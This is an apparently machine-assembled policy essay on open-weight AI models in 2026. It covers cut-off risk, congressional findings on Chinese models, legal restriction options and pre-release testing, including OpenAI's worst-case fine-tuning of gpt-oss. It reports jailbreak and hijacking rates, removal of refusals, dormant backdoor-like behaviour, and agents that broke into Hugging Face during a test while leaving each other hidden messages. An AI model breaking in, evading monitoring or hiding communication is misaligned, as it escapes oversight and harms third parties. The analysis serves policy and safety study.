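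Nobody could download Fable, so foreign customers who wanted security against a cut-off would have had to choose a different and generally weaker model beforehand. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a cut-off lasts and what else is available. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI system saves a company $100,000 a month and that replacing its model would take six months. If the supplier of a closed model cut the company off and it had no fallback, it would lose $600,000 in savings.

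If the company has downloaded an open model instead and the developer stops publishing new versions, the company keeps its copy but gradually falls behind. Suppose this costs it 2% of the monthly saving in the first month, 4% in the second, and so on. The loss over six months is then

2,000 + 4,000 + 6,000 + 8,000 + 10,000 + 12,000 = $42,000

But if the open model is weaker and saves 10% less than the closed one, the company gives up $120,000 a year even if no cut-off happens. It should accept this only if it thinks the yearly chance of a six-month cut-off is roughly 20% or more. This calculation leaves out the lower price of most open models. An interruption like Fable's would cost the company much less, $20,000 if Opus 4.8 did the job 80% as well for a month.

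The suspension is therefore a weak reason for an ordinary company to give up a better closed model, but a stronger reason to keep a tested open model in reserve, which requires little more than storage, some engineering time and reliable access to computing power. A defence ministry or hospital has more to fear from a longer order that covers every American model, and might reasonably spend more on protection. The suspension shows that such an order is legally and practically possible, but not how likely it is. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes American decisions about access to advanced models as made on the fly, which makes them hard to predict.

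### When the supplier of the weights may stop

Countries that turn to open models to avoid this risk depend on developers continuing to publish them. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls that could require licences for some of the most advanced models. *A Closing Door on Open Weights? Implications for AI Sovereignty* (CNAS, 2026) treats the proposal as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long-standing support for open-weight models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now.

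Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains that limits would in practice affect only future releases. A country could therefore keep using its existing systems, but might have to abandon plans for better ones.

Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that the proposal could leave Indian businesses that use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models unsure about future releases, overseas deployment and commercial use. China's commerce ministry says access to certain AI services through apps and APIs would stay outside the controls. An Indian company might then be able to keep using a Chinese model as a service but not download the new weights that would protect it if China switched the service off.

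The Brussels think tank CFG describes Europe as choosing between closed American models and open Chinese ones, and argues that adopting the Chinese ones uncritically replaces one dependency with another. This is right, although losing updates to an open model does less immediate harm than losing access to a closed one. But Europeans who download a Chinese model also take on whatever its developer trained into it. They could use a model from the French company Mistral instead, but its Large 4 scores far below the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government that wants a European supplier therefore has to accept a weaker model or pay to improve one.

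### The House committees on Chinese models

American officials worry about the same dependence. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They gathered documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. The committees call these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That article reviewed parts of the published results and found no claim in them that any of the companies had broken the law.

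OpenRouter is an American service that passes requests to many different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens requested from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), so the Chinese share was between 30% and 60%. An earlier Bloomberg count, cited in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), attributed roughly 60% of American companies' tokens to Chinese models alone. The two figures cover different periods and possibly different users, so they shouldn't be treated as one statistic.

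Neither figure measures the whole American market. The committees warn that spending data can greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because companies also run them privately. But OpenRouter's data also excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the service may attract customers who shop around for lower prices. Its data is good evidence that Chinese models are popular with one group of developers, but it isn't a reliable measure of their share of all American AI use.

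Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. Uren reports that the committees found American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers buy access through an API. The committees did not calculate what it costs companies to run the models themselves.

Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". It has also told CNBC that its AI work runs mainly on American models, according to Cheng's *China's cheap AI flood* (2026).

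DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that one of them, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer, IANS reports, so a record of payments to China would not have shown that either company used Chinese models.

Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Mint reports that the company plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which bought Anysphere in August, also develops the Grok models, so Anysphere has an in-house alternative that most startups lack.

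The committees' chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about the two companies' network equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that AI models could be harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

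The comparison is a useful warning about hidden dependence, but it exaggerates the work of removing a model. Replacing a known model requires changing and testing software, not sending crews to thousands of radio towers. DoorDash's six-month estimate was for one deeply embedded model, and the company said it could switch away from most of its others. A company could avoid much of the tracing problem by recording which models its products contain.

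The investigation found less evidence of harm to American companies than of widespread use. The committees' fifth finding is that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Uren calls this finding "a bit handwavy" because any AI system could have a hidden flaw. He adds that DoorDash already treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the model's files for tampering. According to IANS, the committees also accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

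The committees' most concrete example of damage comes from South Korea, where someone broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Citing public reports, the committees say the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Because it was the attacker who used the open model, the banks would have been just as exposed if no Korean company had ever adopted DeepSeek.

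### What CAISI's tests add

In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The evaluators compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with leading American models on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

The security results matter most to a company that builds on these models. Hijacking attempts were on average 12 times as likely to succeed against AI agents based on the updated R1 as against those based on American frontier models. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that one American model matched DeepSeek's best performance and cost 35% less on average. The price advantage could therefore disappear or reverse when measured by completed work in 2025,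 whereas the committees' 30-to-1 ratio compares the price per token in 2026.

Moonshot's models have advanced quickly since then. CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI tested the hacking ability of its successor, Kimi K3, in two ways:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
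| Score on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn a known flaw into a working attack | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks, out of 41, in which a model could run any code it chose on the target | 0 | 20 |

The first row comes from TechInformed, which also reports that GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it a way into the network. The other rows come from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

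The hijacking tests measure a risk to the company using the model, whose own agent might leak passwords or run malware, while the hacking tests measure a risk to everyone else. A company that only uses K3 to summarise support calls doesn't make it more useful to criminals. Neither kind of test would reveal a hidden instruction that a developer had designed to stay inactive during an evaluation.

CAISI's results also vary between Chinese developers. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, although GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Evaluators can therefore measure resistance to hijacking, and developers can improve it. A buyer or regulator could set a minimum standard for this resistance regardless of where a model was made.

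### Restricting foreign models or funding American ones

*Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, in Yeni Şafak, reports that the committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The committees also propose a national initiative for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared evaluation tools and, in words quoted by Mint, "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. In effect, the closed labs would let others distil their models. They may be difficult to persuade, since the purpose is to produce cheaper alternatives to what they sell.

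The evidence on why companies choose Chinese models mostly supports the second approach. Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and good enough, and a ban would not change those reasons. At the committees' most extreme ratio, a company that spends $10,000 a month on Chinese tokens would pay $300,000 for the same number of American ones. An immediate general ban would also resemble the Fable order for DoorDash, because the company's own government would suddenly forbid a model its systems depend on.

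However, funding American models would not remove a compromised Chinese model already in use. If the government has solid evidence of hidden behaviour, perhaps in the classified annex to the committees' report, it has a reason to restrict that model wherever a failure would be serious. Even without such evidence, keeping hard-to-inspect foreign models out of military and power-grid systems would cause fairly little disruption, since these systems are a small part of the economy, and could prevent very large damage. The same reasoning doesn't apply to uses such as restaurant menus and customer support.

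The South Korean attack supports neither policy very well. An American ban wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from using DeepSeek, and a subsidised American model good enough to replace the Chinese ones might give the same criminal another tool. The security argument for public funding therefore has to be about protection from dependence and hidden flaws rather than from misuse.

The case for large subsidies also weakened after the committees published their finding that the United States lacked an open-weight model with competitive price and performance. Eleven days later, Amazon released Ergo, which comes close to K3.1 Pro in general ability. If Ergo proves as cheap and adaptable in ordinary use, companies will have a domestic replacement developed without public funding, and a narrow restriction on Chinese models will cost them less. If it doesn't, or if Amazon keeps its next model closed,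 public money would be best spent on a dependable series of releases. Foreign governments would also have some reason to prefer those releases to an American service, because Washington could not switch off copies they had already downloaded.

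## What a restriction would consist of and whom it would reach

Governments can restrict open-weight models through several legal measures, each of which binds different people. Kimi K3 is a useful example because American officials discussed what to do about it in July 2026. Suppose an American startup sells a product built on K3, a hobbyist in Ohio has the weights on a hard drive, and a criminal wants to use K3 for hacking. The table shows how each measure would affect these three and K3's developer, Moonshot, if the United States adopted it.

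| Measure | American startup | Moonshot | Hobbyist with a copy | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing above a threshold | Can't publish its own version of K3 | Outside US jurisdiction | Keeps the copy | Still has K3 |
| Ban on domestic use | Has to replace K3 | Loses American users | Breaks the law by running it | Ignores the ban |
| Entity List designation | Can still download K3 | Loses some American supplies | No effect | No effect |
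| Duties on hosting sites and clouds | Has to run K3 on its own machines | Loses American distributors | Keeps the copy | Has to look abroad |
| Export controls on weights | May need a licence to send an unpublished version abroad | Answers mainly to Beijing's controls | Keeps the copy | Still has K3 |
| Liability for misuse | May have to pay for harm its version does | Hard to collect from | Pays for harm they cause | Already risks prison |

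### What Washington considered and what it did

The officials' main complaint was about how Moonshot had built K3, not that its weights would be public. Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable and wrote that it had built "a sophisticated internal platform" to do it, Uren reports. Anthropic had already accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Stout. In September Anthropic put the total at nearly 200 million exchanges and named Alibaba and Z.ai as well, The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

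Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can redesign a model and also train it on Claude's answers. Outsiders can't check, because the evidence is in the logs of companies that compete with Moonshot. But Uren notes that even Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House's account (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

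Shepard and Eastland report that after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, Beijing warned that it would retaliate against any penalties with its own. Uren said it "seems certain" that the administration would put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that it had listed none over distillation by mid-October. Members of Congress instead proposed keeping Chinese models out of government systems, the closed laboratories tightened their defences against distillation, and in November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

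### A ban on publishing above a threshold

The most direct restriction would forbid anyone under US jurisdiction from publishing the weights of a model above some limit. A regulator could easily spot a violation, but by then other people would have copies, so the ban would depend on developers obeying it. Amazon and Meta probably would, because they have a lot to lose, but an employee who leaked the weights anonymously might not be caught.

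Moonshot is in Beijing, so an American ban would not have stopped it from publishing its K3 model. Even an identical model from San Francisco might have been legal, depending on the ban's threshold, which lawmakers have often set at 10²⁶ training calculations. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached that level, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵.

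Counting calculations favours models that use only some of their weights at a time. A common estimate is

training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. A model of the same size that used all its weights for each token would need about 27 times as many calculations to train on the same text. A limit on total weights would cover K3.1 Pro, but developers could avoid the limit by making their models slightly smaller.

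California came fairly close to enacting a rule of this kind in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. It did not forbid open weights as such, but before training a covered model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to shut it down completely. The developer also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon.

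Open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might delete. The final text answered the first objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Li's concern remained, because developers would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from versions that outsiders had modified cheaply. People can easily remove a model's refusals, so a developer could have met that duty only if the model was fairly harmless without them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

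### A ban on using foreign models

A ban on domestic use would force a startup that built its product on K3 to spend months replacing the model. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, objected that such a ban "does nothing" about misuse because it misses the people responsible. A criminal who already risks prison for hacking has little reason to worry about a fine for using a banned model.

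Amodei is right about attacks on other people. His argument is weaker if the danger is a hidden flaw in K3 itself, because the victim would then be the legitimate business using K3, and making that business switch models would protect it.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The model can be hard to find, because a startup that uses Moonshot's K3 pays Moonshot nothing and can rename the model. If the startup has fine-tuned K3 with LoRA, an inspector with both files could see that most of the weights are identical. But if it has trained a different model on K3's answers, the two files share no weights, and the inspector would have to rely on the startup's records.

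The legal authority is also uncertain. The president can block many foreign transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but the law exempts informational materials. Stout points out that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and expects a ban on a free model file to face the same obstacle. Congress could pass a new law without the exemption. Brookings opposes a ban for other reasons. It warns that a ban would invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate, as it says high tariffs on Chinese electric cars have done.

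Congress has so far focused on government use, where enforcement is easier. Zhou describes two proposals. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would make federal agencies remove Chinese models and stop buying software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would apply to the Defense Department. It names ten developers, including Moonshot, and also covers models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantization (compressing the weights). A contractor would probably have to certify that its product contains none of these models, and could lose the contract and owe damages if it lied. The startup could keep K3 for its private customers, but dropping it might be simpler than maintaining two versions.

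### Entity List designation

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may not send certain goods, software and technology without a licence. The list restricts what Americans send to Moonshot, not what they download from it, and US export regulations generally don't cover software that anyone can freely obtain. Stout disagrees with GZERO Media's description of a listing as effectively cutting off American access to the models, and his reading fits the rules better.

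Z.ai's history supports his argument. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu. Z.ai later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and when Hugging Face needed a model to investigate the July break-in, it could legally download one from Z.ai despite the listing.

A listing could still hurt Moonshot by cutting off American equipment and technical help and deterring cautious customers. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that companies could violate export rules through the way they interact with a Chinese model. For instance, the startup could use K3 without sending anything to Moonshot, but it might need a licence to give a listed Moonshot unpublished software that improved the model.

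Treasury sanctions would go further, because they can forbid dealings in both directions. If sanctions prevented large American hosts from signing the agreement that Moonshot requires, those hosts could not offer K3.1 Pro without breaking its licence. People who run the model privately need no such agreement, so sanctions would affect them much less.

### Duties on hosting sites and cloud providers

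The government could also require companies that distribute or host models to block particular ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a general ban on open models but wants to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. He argues that a criminal would have to download such a model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Blocking dangerous models there would push them underground, where stolen credit card numbers and illegal weapons already are. Some criminals would still find them, but he doesn't think that justifies leaving them easily available.

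How well this works depends on what each company can see. A hosting site can identify an exact copy of K3 by its hash, a short code that a program computes from the file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the site would also have to compare weights to recognise altered copies. A cloud provider knows who is paying and how many processors they are using, but a customer who rents a whole machine can hide what runs on it. A duty to check customers' identities would be easier to enforce than a duty to recognise models. SB 1047 included an identity check for customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

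MacCarthy's argument is strongest for very large models such as K3, because most criminals would have to rent the processors to run them. A model small enough for a gaming computer doesn't need the cloud, and anyone who has it can pass on a copy on a portable drive. A criminal could also rent machines abroad, use a stolen cloud account, or download the weights from a Chinese repository.

MacCarthy accepts that the real gap is servers and customers outside the United States. He wants Washington to cooperate with Beijing, and to gain leverage by making safety tests a condition of selling any model in America. Until the two countries agree, duties on American hosts would slow determined criminals but not stop them. The duties might be more effective against people who would misuse a model only if they could get it easily.

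### Export controls on weights

Export controls require a licence to send an item to a foreign country, and sometimes to give it to a foreign national inside the exporting country. Publishing a file online makes it available in every country. If export controls covered published weights, a developer would therefore need the government's permission to publish them at all.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted published weights. Just Security connects the exemption to the backlash against SB 1047, and argues that controls on open models would be porous and could weaken American influence. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

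When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no current rule listed AI models, so it sent Anthropic a private letter. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a law about emerging technologies and on a regulation meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence. The department also treated access to a hosted model as an export, which was new. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considered sanctions law as an alternative and found that neither sanctions law nor export law squarely supported the order.

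Despite its shaky legal basis, the order worked at once because Anthropic could switch the model off. A similar letter to Hugging Face about K3 could at most remove one source of the file. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. K3's file is no longer a chokepoint, but the chips used to train Moonshot's next model still are.

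Only China can directly require Moonshot to get a licence before it publishes weights. ChinaTalk reports that under controls Beijing proposed on 16 October, developers would need licences to export some models, including those with at least 2 trillion weights. The draft exempts weights that are already public, so K3 would not need a licence, but a successor of the same size would. Beijing also told companies to register such exports while it considered the rules, but Moonshot still released K3.1 Pro's weights in the following weeks.

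### Liability for later misuse

A liability rule would leave developers free to publish but let victims sue them afterwards. If a criminal used K3 to shut down a hospital, the hospital could claim that Moonshot should have foreseen the attack and withheld the model. The rule is meant to make developers more careful because they would expect to pay for the harm. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, recently asked Congress for AI liability rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

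The hospital would first have to show that the attacker used K3, which would be hard if the model ran on a private computer. It would then have to persuade a court to hold Moonshot responsible for a crime somebody else chose to commit. If it won, it would need to find assets an American court could seize. Moonshot's income from American hosts might be one source, but much of its property is presumably in China. Victims might find it easier to sue the American startup that adapted K3, even if the startup had made the model no more dangerous.

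Liability also deters small companies too little. Suppose a release is worth $5 million to its developer and has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so a developer that had to pay all of it would not publish. But a developer with only $50 million can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $1 million and publishing is still worthwhile. If victims can trace the damage to the model only half the time, the expected cost falls to $500,000. The government could require developers to carry insurance, but insurers would then have to estimate a risk that researchers can barely measure.

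### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

A ban on publishing weights would almost certainly be challenged on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get permission before they publish. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights are speech at all.

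People who think model weights are protected speech can point to the fight over encryption in the 1990s. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he needed an export licence to post his encryption code online. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges agreed that the code was speech and that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court decided to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court issued a new ruling. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

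Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, also argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set guardrails. He applies both arguments to what models write, but someone could extend them to published weights. The right to receive information matters most for K3, because Moonshot can't claim constitutional rights for what it does in Beijing, but Americans who want to download K3 might claim their own. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist political publications from abroad without having to ask the post office for them.

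The main argument against protecting weights as speech is that they make a model work rather than communicate ideas. Programmers can learn how a method works by reading source code, but nobody can learn much by reading K3's 2.8 trillion numbers. In 2001 a New York appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did when someone ran it.

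In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Muffett dismissed as "Poppycock" a Lawfare essay's case against a general right to distribute weights. He predicted that people would soon print weights on T-shirts, as activists had done with encryption code. Printing K3 at a thousand numbers per shirt would take 2.8 billion shirts. Its size doesn't settle whether the First Amendment protects its weights, because the amendment protects digital films, which are also long strings of unreadable numbers. But playing a film shows what its makers chose to express, while running a model produces new text for each user and can also carry out actions. Courts might therefore give weights some protection and still allow narrow restrictions on what a model can do.

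Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, even though it is an open question whether the Constitution requires them. These protections might resemble the rules the Supreme Court set for film censors in 1965, which required them to decide quickly, go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film, and prove their case there. A system that let an official delay an open model indefinitely without giving reasons would be hard to defend under those rules. Bans on government use raise fewer First Amendment problems, because the government is mostly choosing what to buy.

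### Indirect restrictions on chips and distillation

Chip controls and limits on distillation largely avoid the speech question because they restrict what a laboratory needs to build its next model, rather than what it may publish. Until November, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best processors could often rent them in another country. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some overseas data centres that provide large amounts of this computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that some members of Congress want to go further and permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

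The rule could hurt Moonshot badly because it rents much of its computing power abroad. Anonymous sources familiar with the company told Reuters that if it lost all of its overseas access, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, The Business Times reports. They estimate that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is already trying to rent more capacity in Europe.

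Measures against distillation fall mainly to the companies whose models others copy. Stout argues that these companies are in the best position to stop it because they can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of questions before any regulator can. Even so, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic first complained about average only about 670 per account, which an honest customer could easily match. Zhou reports that Anthropic has since limited users' ability to edit past conversations, restricted and banned suspicious accounts, and started charging for some malicious requests. Anthropic says this cut by 90% to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that others could extract, and that its detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. With ten million honest accounts, an error rate of 0.1% would still wrongly flag 10,000.

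The defences seem to be having some effect. One of Reuters' sources said they were part of the reason Z.ai had not finished GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation mainly slow the smaller updates between major releases, while limits on computing power slow the training of flagship models.

Neither kind of restriction affects K3. The startup can keep selling its product, the hobbyist keeps the file, and the criminal loses only some of the improvements that later models would have brought. As Amodei wants, both restrictions also apply whether or not a Chinese company plans to publish its next model. Chan expects American models to pull further ahead in the near term, but he thinks the switch to Chinese chips could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to such restrictions in the longer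 term.

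## How mandatory testing before release would work

Under mandatory testing, testers would examine what a model can do before its release, and the developer could publish it only if the results were acceptable. Lawmakers would have to decide which models need testing, who tests them, which dangers to test for, what counts as failing and what happens to a model that fails.

### Which models need a test

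Most models couldn't help anyone do serious harm, so testing all of them would waste money. The simplest filter is the amount of computing used in training, because the developer knows it in advance. Anthropic's June 2026 framework sets the threshold for testing at 10²⁵ calculations, combined with conditions on revenue or research spending. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*) and the FRONTIER Act in the House (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026) both use 10²⁶.

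Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, objects that Anthropic's limit is 1% of the roughly 10²⁷ calculations that today's frontier models take. But the higher limit in the two bills would not have covered any of the Chinese open-weight models released by 20 October, including GLM-5.3, even if an American company had made them.

Testing requirements could also depend on a company's size. According to Amuse on X, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and have auditors check each year that they follow it. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. A smaller company could therefore publish a dangerous model without a verifier having judged its framework.

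Amodei's July standard, "sufficiently capable", tracks the actual danger most closely, but nobody knows how capable a model is before testing it. A regulator could therefore run a cheap automated screening on every model above a low computing limit, then fully test those that score high. Suppose 40 models a year exceed the limit, a screening costs $20,000 and a full test costs $2 million. Screening all 40 and fully testing five would cost $10.8 million, compared with $80 million for fully testing all 40.

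### What testers look for

Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework covers AI that speeds up AI development, in addition to the cyber, biological and alignment risks in Amodei's July statement.

Cyber tests can closely resemble real attacks. Testers copy a program or a company network into an isolated environment and see whether the model can break in. In biology, having a novice try to make a real pathogen would be too dangerous, so testers use substitutes, such as questions about why a harmless experiment failed. Alignment tests check whether a model deceives its operators, evades monitoring or goes beyond its instructions. These are the hardest to interpret, because a model that behaves well in many tests may still behave badly in a situation they didn't cover.

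Testing can cause harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the agents left messages for each other on defunct web pages and old wikis. A law that sends the most dangerous models to more testers would therefore need rules on how testers contain them.

### Why open and closed models need different tests

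Testers of a closed model can attack the developer's whole service, including its filters and monitoring, and count how often they get through. Because users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, its testers have to find out what it could do after a determined user modifies it.

Suppose testers measure what a malicious user can do with what the developer provides, and a model fails if attackers succeed on more than 10% of a set of attack tasks. Two identical models can each complete 60% of the tasks. One runs behind filters that block 95% of harmful requests, so attackers succeed on 3% of tasks. The other can be downloaded and run without those filters, so attackers succeed on 60%. Only the closed model passes, even though testers applied the same standard to both.

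A fair test of the closed model would also check how well the company protects its weights, because anyone who steals them can do anything that a user of the open model can.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public example of a worst-case test is the one OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Until then, developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could.

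They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who still couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then did what such an attacker might do:

1. They removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. After they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, the refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities.
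2. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. This included laboratory procedures into which another OpenAI model had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had standard hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites with the solutions.

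They compared the biology results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. They compared the hacking results only with o3's. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
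|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge about biological threats | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | Too close to separate from all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
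| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

On the long-answer test, the released model scored about zero because it refused every question. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have revealed almost nothing about the model's knowledge. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

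Training for hacking made little difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed in ordinary ways, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example while searching open-source code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

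OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, partly because other open models were already nearly as capable. The researchers did not fine-tune those models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they could have underestimated the danger, because their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and they gave the model only basic tools. Some results were uncertain by several percentage points.

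OpenAI also chose the tests, ran most of them and decided whether to release its own product. SecureBio, a non-profit, worked with it on the four outside biology tests but had no power to stop the release. A legal duty to test would change who controls the process more than it would change the testing method. The results are also out of date as a guide to open models in general. None of the models tested could get through the simulated networks without hints, but less than a year later Kimi K3 got about halfway through a different simulated network.

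### What counts as failing

Regulators can't work out how much harm a model would cause from its test scores alone. Someone also has to estimate how many people would misuse it, how many would succeed, and how many of those could have succeeded without it.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a release only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Politico. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model. An evaluator who foresaw such harm would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to block the release.

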